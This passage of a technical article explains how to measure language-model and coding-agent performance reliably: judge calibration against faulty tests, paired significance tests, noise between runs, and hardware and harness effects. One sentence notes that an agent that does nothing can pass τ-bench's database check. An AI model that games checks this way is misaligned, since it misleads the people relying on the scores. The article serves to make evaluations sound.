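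Suppose 600 of model A's 1,000 outputs really are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct outputs and 30% of the incorrect ones. If narrow tests fail 10% of the correct outputs, the failed group contains 400 incorrect outputs and 60 correct ones. The judge accepts 120 of those incorrect outputs and 54 of the correct ones, or 174 of 460, so its measured false acceptance rate is 38% instead of 30%.

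The table compares model A with a stronger model whose outputs are correct 90% of the time. The judge treats both models alike, and its mistakes are unrelated to the tests' mistakes.

| Fault in the tests | Sensitivity, model A | False acceptance, model A | Sensitivity, stronger model | False acceptance, stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 30% | 90% | 30% |
| Fail 10% of correct outputs | 90% | 38% | 90% | 58% |
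| Pass 10% of incorrect outputs | 86% | 30% | 89% | 30% |

Narrow tests raise the measured false acceptance rate, and weak tests lower the measured sensitivity. Narrow tests distort the false acceptance rate most when the model is strong, because it produces many correct outputs that can be mislabelled and few incorrect ones. An evaluator who trusted the tests' labels would conclude that the judge was far more lenient towards the stronger model.

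A judge can also look better than it is if it misses the same bugs as the tests. Suppose weak tests pass 40 of model A's 400 incorrect outputs, and the judge accepts 120 of the 400, including those 40. Its measured false acceptance rate falls from 30% to 22% and its measured sensitivity rises from 90% to 91%, so its Youden's J appears to be 0.68 instead of 0.60.

Neither correction method removes these errors. Both estimate the share of outputs that would pass the tests, so with the narrow tests, model A's corrected score would be 54%, although 60% of its outputs are correct. A larger calibration set would only make the 54% estimate more precise.

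### Li's re-examination of disagreements

Narrow tests could therefore explain why judges seemed more lenient towards strong models in Li's study of coding agents. To check, Li used GPT-5.5 to referee 489 patches in the review mentioned earlier, most of them cases where the judges and the tests disagreed. Li did not give it the test results or the judges' verdicts, and instructed it to accept a patch that fixed the issue as described, even if the patch would fail a test over an unstated detail.

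| Test result | Judges' verdicts | Patches reviewed | Test result disputed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Most accept | 175 | 41 (23%) |
| Pass | Most reject | 175 | 86 (49%) |
| Fail | All reject | 69 | 2 (3%) |
| Pass | All accept | 70 | 2 (3%) |

In 18 of the 41 disputed failures, GPT-5.5 flagged that the tests might require more than the issue specified. This proportion doesn't give the tests' overall error rate, because Li deliberately sampled more disagreements than agreements.

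Narrow tests don't seem to explain the judges' apparent leniency. If they did, the referee should have disputed more of the strong models' failures, but as noted earlier, it didn't. When Li adjusted the judges' error rates for the disputed labels, the average false acceptance rate fell only from 59% to 57% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 61% to 57% for GPT-5 mini and from 37% to 34% for GPT-6 Sol. The adjusted rates remained strongly correlated with the models' solve rates.

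The referee, like the judges, read the code without running it, so it may share their mistakes. The 49% figure is especially doubtful because the referee was rejecting code that had passed its tests, and language models often reject correct code for faults it doesn't have. Seeing the maintainers' fix may also have made the referee more likely to reject patches that took a different approach. The low figures for agreements don't prove those labels right either, since the tests, the judges and the referee could all have missed the same bug.

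### When a patch passes the tests but fails review

A reviewer may reject working code for reasons that no test covers. In METR's study, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models from 2024 and 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

Maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written patches that their projects had already merged, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests.

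Only some of these rejections are evidence of faulty tests. Some patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, which better tests could have caught. Others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests weren't meant to measure. Leaving out code quality can affect comparisons between models, since GPT-5's was much worse than that of Anthropic's models. The change from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, so a test score would miss much of the benefit.

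Human review is not a perfect standard either. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), three developers at Google assessed 52 test-passing patches, each using criteria they had written themselves. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.31. Three new reviewers who shared a detailed rubric for each bug reached a kappa of 0.66.

The team then had a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, use such rubrics to assess 115 patches that had all passed their tests. The judge's kappa with the human consensus was 0.57 overall and 0.75 on patches where the reviewers had all agreed. It was still too lenient, since the reviewers considered 35% of the patches it accepted to be invalid. But an evaluator who calibrated this judge against the tests would conclude that it was too strict, because every patch had passed and so every rejection, even a justified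 one, would count as an error.

Li notes that even very poor agents can game τ-bench's database check, citing *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). For example, an agent that does nothing could pass when the database should stay unchanged. A judge that rejected this agent would disagree with the test result even though it was right about the quality of the service. A similar disagreement, over a written policy, is one reason GPT-6 Sol reversed the ranking of Claude and GPT-4o.

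Li therefore argues that developers must choose the standard before they calibrate. If they want to know how often code passes the tests, they should instruct the judge to assess only that. If they want code that maintainers would merge, they need calibration labels from reviewers.

### When label errors cancel between two models

Like a language-model judge, tests have a sensitivity and a false acceptance rate. If these rates are the same for two models, the gap between their solve rates is the true gap multiplied by the tests' J. Tests that fail 10% of correct outputs and pass 10% of incorrect ones have a J of 0.8. They would shrink a true gap of 10 points to 8, but two equally good models would still tie. Similarly, a task that no model can pass lowers every score without adding to the gap.

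Test errors don't cancel out between models if one model has information that helps it pass a faulty test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed it knew about the parameter from the project's release notes. Those 31 tasks are worth 6 points on the benchmark, enough to put GPT-5.2 ahead of an equally capable model that hadn't seen such material.

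Weak tests can also help some models more than others. The table shows how the SWE-ABS tests changed the scores of four leading agents.

| Agent | Original tests | Strengthened tests | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | −16.6 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | −12.0 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | −15.6 |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | −13.0 |

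TRAE went from 1.4 points ahead of live-SWE-agent to 3.2 points behind, and the last two went from a tie to a gap of 2.6 points. The choice of tests can therefore change a gap by more than four points. The new order isn't necessarily the right one, since the added tests may also favour some agents.

### Reducing and reporting label errors

Evaluators can strengthen tests without making them too narrow by checking each new test against more than one correct solution. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) did this for SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. Models from two families looked for wrong patches among those that had passed the tests, without seeing the tests or the maintainers' fix. The study accepted a model's suspicion only if running the code produced a counterexample, which then became a candidate test. It left 172 patches unresolved because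 both families considered them wrong but running the code had produced no counterexample.

The resulting 493 tests rejected 264 of 484 patches known to be wrong. The researchers added no tests for another 81 tasks where wrong patches had passed, mostly because the maintainers' fix was the only known correct solution. Without a second correct solution, they couldn't check whether a new test was too narrow.

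Auditing disagreements between the judge and the tests is an efficient way to find wrong labels. In Farrag's replication of the code-review study, for example, many rejections that had been counted as judge errors turned out to be correct. Running the code on a disputed input gives better evidence than a second model's opinion. But correcting only the disagreements makes the judge look more accurate than it is, since each corrected label turns an apparent mistake into a correct verdict. The evaluator should also check a random sample of agreements, then weight the results for agreements and disagreements by their shares of all outputs.

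Evaluators should also report the judge's error rates and the gap between models under both the original and the revised labels. If the same model leads by a similar margin under both, the faults the audit found don't explain its lead. If the order reverses, as it did for TRAE and live-SWE-agent, evaluators should not name a winner until someone has checked the patches whose labels changed.

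## When is a gap between two models larger than sampling noise?

On a benchmark of 500 tasks, with one attempt at each, a gap between two models usually has to be about 4 points before sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. The threshold depends mainly on how many tasks one model solves and the other fails, and it is higher when the tasks come in related groups. It doesn't account for differences in hardware, time limits or the program that runs the model.

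The calculations here assume that every task has a reliable test. Judged scores have the same sampling noise, and correcting them for the judge's errors adds more noise.

### Margins of error for scores and gaps

The first full account of these statistics for language models came from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set of similar tasks. The score on the benchmark is then an estimate of the solve rate on the larger set. For a model that solves a share p of n tasks:

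**standard error of one score = √[ p(1 − p) / n ]**

If tasks give partial credit, the variance of the task scores replaces p(1 − p).

Suppose models A and B now face a new set of 500 tasks. A solves 330 of them (66%) and B solves 315 (63%). The standard errors are 2.1 points for A and 2.2 for B. An outsider who knows only the two scores has to combine these as if the models had faced separate sets of tasks:

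**standard error of an unpaired gap = √(A's standard error² + B's standard error²)**

This gives a standard error of 3.0 points, so the margin of error at 95% confidence is 5.9 points. The 95% interval for A's 3-point lead is therefore −2.9 to +8.9 points.

An evaluator with the task-by-task results can do better. The table shows how the two models' results overlap.

| | B solves | B fails | Total |
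|---|---|---|---|
| **A solves** | 280 | 50 | 330 |
| **A fails** | 35 | 135 | 170 |
| **Total** | 315 | 185 | 500 |

The whole gap comes from the 85 tasks that only one model solves. In a paired comparison, the evaluator calculates the difference between the models on each task (+1, 0 or −1) and finds the standard error of the average difference. If a is the share of tasks that only A solves and b the share that only B solves:

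**standard error of a paired gap = √{ [ a + b − (a − b)² ] / n }**

With a = 0.10 and b = 0.07, the standard error is 1.8 points and the margin is 3.6 points. The interval for A's lead narrows to between −0.6 and +6.6 points, which still includes zero.

Pairing helps because a hard task lowers both models' scores and leaves the gap unchanged. The more the two models succeed and fail on the same tasks, the larger the benefit. If both scores have the same standard error and the correlation between the models' results is r, pairing multiplies the standard error of the gap by √(1 − r). Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular benchmarks, which would lower the standard error by 16% to 45%. In this example r is 0.63, close to the 0.615 that Li measured between successive coding agents. Pairing requires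 no extra runs, only each model's result on each task.

### McNemar's exact test

An evaluator can also test the gap with McNemar's exact test, which uses only the 85 tasks that exactly one of the two models solves. If A and B were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that solves any given task in this set. The test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), for example, uses it to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B.

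For 85 fair tosses, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 50 to 35, in either direction, is 0.13. This is the p-value, and by convention a result is statistically significant if it is below 0.05. To reach that threshold, A would have needed at least 53 of the 85 tasks, a lead of 4.2 points. The p-value means that equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven in about 13% of such comparisons, not that there is a 13% chance that the models are equally good.

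The test doesn't use the 415 tasks on which the models agree, so the same gap can be strong or weak evidence depending on how often the models disagree. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives real examples from a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro with 642 tasks. It reports runs of the open-weight model Kimi K3 in three harnesses, mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode.

| Comparison for Kimi K3 | Solved only in the first | Solved only in the second | Gap | p-value |
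|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent and Pi | 20 | 10 | +1.6 | 0.10 |
| OpenCode and Pi | 17 | 6 | +1.7 | 0.03 |

The gaps are almost equal, but only the second is significant, because those two harnesses gave different outcomes on fewer tasks. An unpaired comparison would not have found it significant, since the margin of error from the two scores alone is 1.9 points. The second gap was also one of nine comparisons in the study, which makes its p-value of 0.03 weaker evidence.

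The test also sets a minimum lead for significance. If one model solves five tasks that the other fails, and the other solves none that the first fails, the p-value is 0.06. With six such tasks it is 0.03. A lead of fewer than six tasks therefore can't be significant at the 0.05 level, however large the benchmark. On the same 642 tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 638 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 636. The p-value for that two-task lead is at least 0.5, whichever tasks they failed.

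### Related tasks

These formulas assume that each task is an independent draw, but many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Clustered standard errors allow for this. Miller's formula starts from the ordinary variance of the score and adds a term for every pair of different tasks in the same group:

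**clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × sum of (score on task i − average) × (score on task j − average)**

The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. If a model tends to do well on some groups and badly on others, most of the products are positive and the variance grows. If results within a group are unrelated, the products cancel on average and the variance stays about the same. For a paired gap, the evaluator uses the task-by-task differences between the models instead of the scores.

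Miller applied the formula to Anthropic's models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered standard error ÷ ordinary one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (each mathematics problem in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 |

DROP's 9,622 questions therefore measure a model's score only about as precisely as 1,030 unrelated questions would.

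When all groups have the same size m, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. If the 500 tasks in the example came in 100 groups of five, and ρ for the differences between A and B were 0.1, the variance would grow by a factor of 1.4 and the margin would rise from 3.6 points to 4.3.

In programming benchmarks, the groups are often software projects, such as the 12 in SWE-bench Verified. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) analysed 129 public submissions and found that the project typically accounted for only 3.4% of the variance in a submission's results. Even this small share matters when an evaluator takes many tasks from a few projects. A submission's score typically varied by 7.1 points between random selections of 40 tasks, and by 9.0 points when the 40 tasks came from two projects, with 20 from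 each.

The effect was much larger on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants with different names and numbers. The standard deviation was 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates and 9.2 points for ten variants of each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

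The usual corrections need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu tried the cluster bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing whole groups from the data. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% of the time with two software projects, and never with one, because one project can't be used to estimate how much projects differ. When Qiu instead estimated ρ from earlier results and widened the ordinary interval accordingly, the intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time on both benchmarks.

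Qiu and Miller measured the effect on single scores. The effect on a paired gap may be smaller, since the difficulty of a project that is hard for both models partly cancels out. It won't disappear if one model is particularly good at some projects.

### Noise from tasks and noise from repeated runs

Sampling noise comes from the choice of tasks and from variation between runs. A model that solves a task in 70% of attempts will either pass or fail it in a single run.

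Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the noise between runs on SWE-bench Verified. They ran three open-weight models in two harnesses, at two settings each, and repeated every combination ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

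Small differences early in an attempt can decide the outcome. In two runs on one task, the model Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words). One run then continued with "Let me search", searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The other continued with "Let me check", searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Newer models' scores also vary between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026) ran several models three times each on 32 web applications. The standard deviation between runs was 0.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and about 2.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the 0.1-point gap between the last two is not evidence that either is better. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation.

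The evaluator shouldn't add this noise to the margins calculated earlier. When each model attempts each task once, the task-by-task differences already contain both kinds of noise, so the margin of 3.6 points covers both. The standard deviation between runs doesn't include noise from the choice of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. That many runs is enough to establish that one agent is better on these 500 tasks, but not that it would be better on another 500 tasks of the same kind, which is usually what a developer wants to know.

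#### How averaging runs helps

Averaging several runs reduces only the noise between runs. If each model attempts every task K times:

**variance of a paired gap = (task variance + run variance / K) / n**

Here the task variance measures how much the true difference between the models varies from task to task, and the run variance is the sum of the two models' variances across repeated runs of the same task. If two thirds of the variance in the example came from runs, running each model five times would reduce the margin from 3.6 points to 2.5, and a 3-point lead would be significant. With unlimited runs the margin would fall to 2.1 points, and only more tasks could reduce it further.

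The evaluator must first average the runs for each task, then calculate the standard error across the 500 averages. Treating the 2,500 results from five runs as separate tasks would give a margin of 1.6 points, which is too small because repeated attempts at one task are not independent.

For a single score, Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of solving a task is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across tasks. Compared with one run per task, two runs cut the score's variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two thirds.

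Miller advises against removing the noise between runs by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. In a true-or-false version of the same example, a model at temperature 0 always gives its likelier answer, so it always gets a task right if it would have done so 60% of the time, and always gets it wrong if it would have been right only 40% of the time. The noise between runs disappears, but the variance between tasks triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and the total stays the same. Averaging repeated runs can't reduce the noise that remains.

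Temperature 0 doesn't make runs identical, partly because rounding can vary when the hardware processes many requests together. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the standard deviation between runs was no smaller at temperature 0. The setting can also change what the evaluation measures. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 31% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20% at temperature 0.

#### Which kind of noise is larger

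Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of noise in more than 100,000 comparisons between pairs of models. In paired comparisons, the noise between runs was usually larger than the noise from the choice of tasks. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that each model answered about 1,000 times, the standard error from the choice of tasks was typically less than half of that from runs. This is probably because the same problems tend to be hard for models with similar scores, so most of the task noise cancels out, while the noise between runs doesn't.

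Averaging can therefore make a gap statistically significant. Wang compared two versions of a model trained in different ways from the same starting point. On SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per task, the gap was 1.7 times its standard error, below the 1.96 needed for significance. After averaging over five consecutive stages of training, the gap was 3.5 times its standard error.

Dan and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses, and their results also suggest substantial noise between runs. The task accounted for 32% of the variance in outcomes, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. Almost all of the rest, 65%, was unexplained. The researchers attribute this unexplained variance to differences between runs, but because each model-harness pair attempted each task only once, it also includes the effect of some tasks suiting a particular model or harness.

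A higher average isn't always what a user needs. In one of Wang's examples, one model solves each task in 10% of its attempts, while another always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. The second has the higher average, 50% against 10%, but a developer who can run tests and retry as often as necessary would eventually solve every task with the first.

### A rule of thumb for published scores

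Readers of a leaderboard often have only the scores, so they can't calculate a paired margin. Wang found that the paired standard error is nevertheless predictable on most benchmarks:

**standard error of a paired gap ≈ standard error of one score**

For models that solve about 75% of 500 tasks, the paired formula gives a standard error of 1.9 points, so a gap has to reach about 3.8 points to be significant. With the unpaired formula, it would have to reach 5.4 points.

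Wang explains the rule with a simple model of task difficulty. Suppose two equally strong models each solve a task with probability u. The probability that exactly one of them solves it is 2u(1 − u), which is small for easy and hard tasks and largest when u is one half. If most tasks are either easy or hard for models of that strength, in the proportions Wang assumes, the average of 2u(1 − u) over all tasks is p(1 − p), where p is the models' solve rate. At a 75% solve rate, the two models would get different results on about 94 of 500 tasks.

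In the example with A and B, the rule gives a margin of 4.2 points. The actual margin was 3.6, because the models had different results on 85 tasks, fewer than the 112 the rule predicts. The rule is therefore a good first check, but task-by-task results are better where a leaderboard publishes them.

Combining pairing with averaging helps most. Wang gives the following approximate figures for models that solve half of HumanEval's 164 tasks.

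| Method | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaging many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaging many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The rule doesn't hold on multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing. Their lucky guesses are unrelated, so the noise is closer to the unpaired figure. Two comparisons on SWE-bench Verified involving SWE-Fixer were also exceptions. One version of that system filtered existing answers instead of generating new ones. Wang didn't adjust for related tasks, so the threshold would be higher on a benchmark whose tasks fall into strongly related groups.

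### The smallest gap an evaluation can detect

An evaluator can calculate before running anything whether a benchmark is large enough for the comparison. A gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, chance would push the measured gap below the threshold half of the time. For the measured gap to exceed the threshold 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because a normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value in only 20% of cases. Adding the two gives:

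**minimum detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error**

With 500 tasks and a paired standard error of 1.84 points, the minimum detectable difference between A and B is 5.2 points. If A's true lead were 3 points, an evaluation like this one would give a significant result only about 37% of the time. The p-value of 0.13 is therefore poor evidence that the models are equally good. A significant result would also overstate a 3-point lead, because a measured gap must exceed 3.6 points to be significant.

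Writing the standard error as √(variance / n) and solving for n gives the number of tasks needed to detect a true gap of δ:

**number of tasks = 2.8² × variance of the task-by-task difference / δ²**

The evaluator would need about 1,475 tasks to detect a 3-point gap between A and B with 80% probability. Detecting a gap half that size would take four times as many tasks. The next table uses Wang's rule to show what gaps benchmarks of different sizes can detect between models with solve rates near 75% and one attempt per task.

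| Number of tasks | Smallest significant gap | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.5 points | 12.1 points |
| 500 | 3.8 points | 5.4 points |
| 1,000 | 2.7 points | 3.8 points |
| 2,000 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 5,000 | 1.2 points | 1.7 points |

In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 969 questions, so Miller advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. The example assumes that there is no noise between runs and that the difference between the models' scores has a variance of 1/9. Miller derives the 1/9 from evenly spread scores with a correlation of 0.5 between the models, but that correlation gives a variance of 1/12 and about 727 questions. A variance of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third.

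The assumption of no noise between runs matters more. If each model answered once and its chance of success were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, the variance would rise from 1/9 to 4/9, and detecting a 3-point gap would take almost 3,900 questions. Miller calculates that with 198 questions, increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

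### Small benchmarks

The margins so far rely on a normal approximation, which assumes the chance error in a score follows a bell curve. That works well with thousands of tasks, but many specialised benchmarks have fewer than 100. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators shouldn't use the approximation with fewer than a few hundred tasks.

The approximation fails because it estimates the uncertainty from the score itself. If a model solves all 20 tasks in a benchmark, p(1 − p) is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, as if the model could never fail. If it solves 18, the interval extends past 100%. The table compares the approximation with three alternatives.

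| Method | 95% interval, 18 of 20 solved | 95% interval, 20 of 20 solved |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 77% to 103% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 70% to 97% | 84% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 68% to 99% | 83% to 100% |
| Bayesian, all solve rates equally likely beforehand | 70% to 97% | 84% to 100% |

The Wilson interval contains every solve rate that a significance test wouldn't reject given the observed score, using the standard error implied by each rate. The Clopper–Pearson interval does the same with exact probabilities. The Bayesian interval comes from assuming that every solve rate is equally likely and then updating on the results, which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

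Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true solve rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller benchmarks. Ordinary bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling individual questions, were also too narrow. Wilson and Bayesian intervals were accurate at every size, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. For small benchmarks whose questions fall into related groups, only intervals from a Bayesian model of those groups were accurate.

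In their main simulations, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true solve rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, which somewhat favours that method. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were less accurate but generally still no worse than those based on the normal approximation.

The number of failures matters as well as the number of tasks. Claude Opus 5 failed only four of Dan and colleagues' 642 tasks. The normal interval for its score runs from 98.8% to 100.0%, and the Wilson interval they report runs from 98.4% to 99.8%.

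Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for paired comparisons on small benchmarks, one that allows for the correlation between the models. McNemar's exact test also avoids the normal approximation. With 15 tasks, a lead must be at least six tasks, or 40 points, to be significant under this test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same 15 customer-service tasks, with identical settings and a temperature of 0. The model scored 73% on the first run and 87% on the second.

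### Hardware, time limits and harnesses

A coding agent installs software, runs programs and waits for results, so its score also depends on the computer it uses. This effect is systematic, so running more tasks doesn't remove it.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks for agents. The team ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six settings for memory and processing power. The strictest setting stopped an agent's environment as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the loosest had no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than at the strictest setting.

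Raising the limit to three times the recommended resources reduced infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but it had no significant effect on the success rate, because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, the success rate rose by almost 4 percentage points, while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6 points. The agents could now use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software libraries.

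Giving both models the same limits is therefore fairer, but the choice of limit can still favour one of them. In one task that requires fitting a statistical model, some agents start by installing a standard set of data-science libraries, which exhausts the memory under a tight limit before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and are unaffected. A tight limit favours the second group, while a loose one lets both approaches work.

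Memory mattered less on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 of its problems ten times each, and raising memory to five times the usual amount increased the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises doubting leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their settings. It also reports that scores seem to vary with the time of day, probably because the service running the model slows down when busy, but it hasn't measured this.

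A time limit can produce a small gap between two models. Dan and colleagues gave each agent 50 minutes per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit on 78 of the 642 tasks, and its unfinished work passed the tests on 65 of them. If it had solved the other 13 with more time, its score would have risen 2 points, from 94.9% to 96.9%, level with GPT-6 Astra. It would probably have solved only some of them, so the time limit probably explains only part of the gap, and perhaps little of it.

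Changing the harness can shift a model's score by more than a small gap between two models. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 of 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites differences between harnesses on SWE-bench Verified of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking.

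Dan and colleagues found smaller effects in a more controlled comparison that used the same tasks, time limit and attempt rules for every harness. The best and worst of three harnesses differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 points for Kimi K3, but by 7.5 points for a weaker model, Inkling. Stronger models may depend less on the harness, although scores above 95% also leave little room for differences. Because the effect may differ between the two models being compared, a gap between scores from different harnesses reflects the combinations of model and harness, not the models alone.

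Benchmark maintainers can reduce these effects by setting generous limits. The Terminal-Bench team did this for version 4.0, using Anthropic's method of first running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that don't affect the scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which the leading models rarely or never reach. Because the limits and the set of tasks changed, the team requires new runs for version 4.0 instead of carrying over earlier scores.

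## When should two close models be reported as tied?

Two models are tied only if the evidence rules out any difference large enough to matter. Most close pairs on current leaderboards are undecided rather than tied, because the evaluation was too small to confirm or rule out a difference. When the scores come from a judge, a lead counts as real only if it also exceeds the largest error that the judge's bias toward either model could plausibly cause.

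### How more tasks make a false lead look real

In the earlier example, models A and B are equally good, but the judge's leniency towards B's failures gives B a false 4-point lead. The table shows a typical result when the evaluator draws separate tasks for each model.

| Tasks per model | Margin of error | 95% interval for B's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.1 points | −0.1 to 8.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 points | 2.7 to 5.3 |
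| 100,000 | 0.4 points | 3.6 to 4.4 |

With 1,000 tasks, the interval just includes zero, so the evaluator names no winner. That is correct, but only because the sample is too noisy to reveal the judge's bias. About 48% of evaluations this size would give B a significant lead, as would nearly all evaluations with 10,000 tasks.

Running the same judge again doesn't expose the bias either. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge ten models ten times, then did the same with three Claude judges. Ayyagari had listed an expected order for 15 pairs of models, based mostly on vendors' model tiers and public leaderboards. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 12 of these orders in every run, but only 8 held for every judge that assessed them.

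A second judge is a useful check, because if the two judges rank a pair of models in opposite orders, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because judges can share a bias, as the OpenAI and Google judges did in Li's study of coding agents.

### A rule for uncorrected scores

An evaluator who has only judged scores can name a winner if:

**judged gap > sampling margin + bound on model-dependent judge error**

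The judged gap equals the true gap times J, plus the error from the judge treating the two models differently, plus chance error. If J is positive and the judged gap is larger than the most that unequal treatment and chance could plausibly add, the leading model really is better. Its true lead is at least as large as the remainder after subtracting that maximum, because J can't exceed 1.

Suppose the bound for A and B is 5 points. For the models not to be reported as tied, B's lead would have to exceed 9.1 points with 1,000 tasks and 6.3 points with 10,000. Even with unlimited tasks, it would have to exceed 5 points, which is the judge's resolution limit for this pair. B's false lead of 4 points would therefore be reported as a tie with any number of tasks.

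Tested tasks can supply the bound if both models have attempted some. The evaluator can measure the judge's sensitivity and false acceptance rate for each model on those tasks. The last two terms of Li's formula for the judged gap then give an estimate of how much the differences in these rates add to the gap. The bound is whichever end of the estimate's 95% interval is further from zero. With 200 randomly chosen tested outputs from each of A and B, the estimate would typically be 4.0 points with a margin of 7.4, so the bound would be 11.4 points. With 1,000 judged tasks, a lead would then have to exceed 15.5 points. With 1,000 tested outputs from each model, the bound would fall to 7.3 points.

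An evaluator with that much test data should correct the gap and test the corrected difference instead. With the same 200 tested outputs and 1,000 judged tasks, applying PPI++ to each model gives a margin of about 8.1 points for the gap in solve rates. This margin needs no added bound, because the tests have already measured how the judge scores each model. The correction must use each model's own test results, since applying one model's error rates to another produced a significant but false lead in Fiedler's mathematics comparison.

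The rule is most useful when the new model has no test results. The evaluator can then calculate the model-dependent error for many pairs of older models and use the largest value as the bound. In Li's 20 pairs of successive coding agents, unequal error added an average of 6.8 points to the newer version's lead, so a safe bound for those judges would be well above 6.8 points. This approach assumes that the judge's error differs no more between the new model and an older one than it did between the older models. That is doubtful for a model stronger than any before it, because Li's judges became more lenient as models improved.

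### The resolution limit that Faros reports

Faros measured the smallest gap between models that its own judge, which scores patches from 0 to 1, could reliably detect. The gap was about 0.07 in average score, which corresponded to about ten percentage points of solve rate. Faros doesn't define "reliably". It treats smaller gaps as ties, but many of those comparisons are probably undecided, and a gap of nine points could matter a great deal to a customer.

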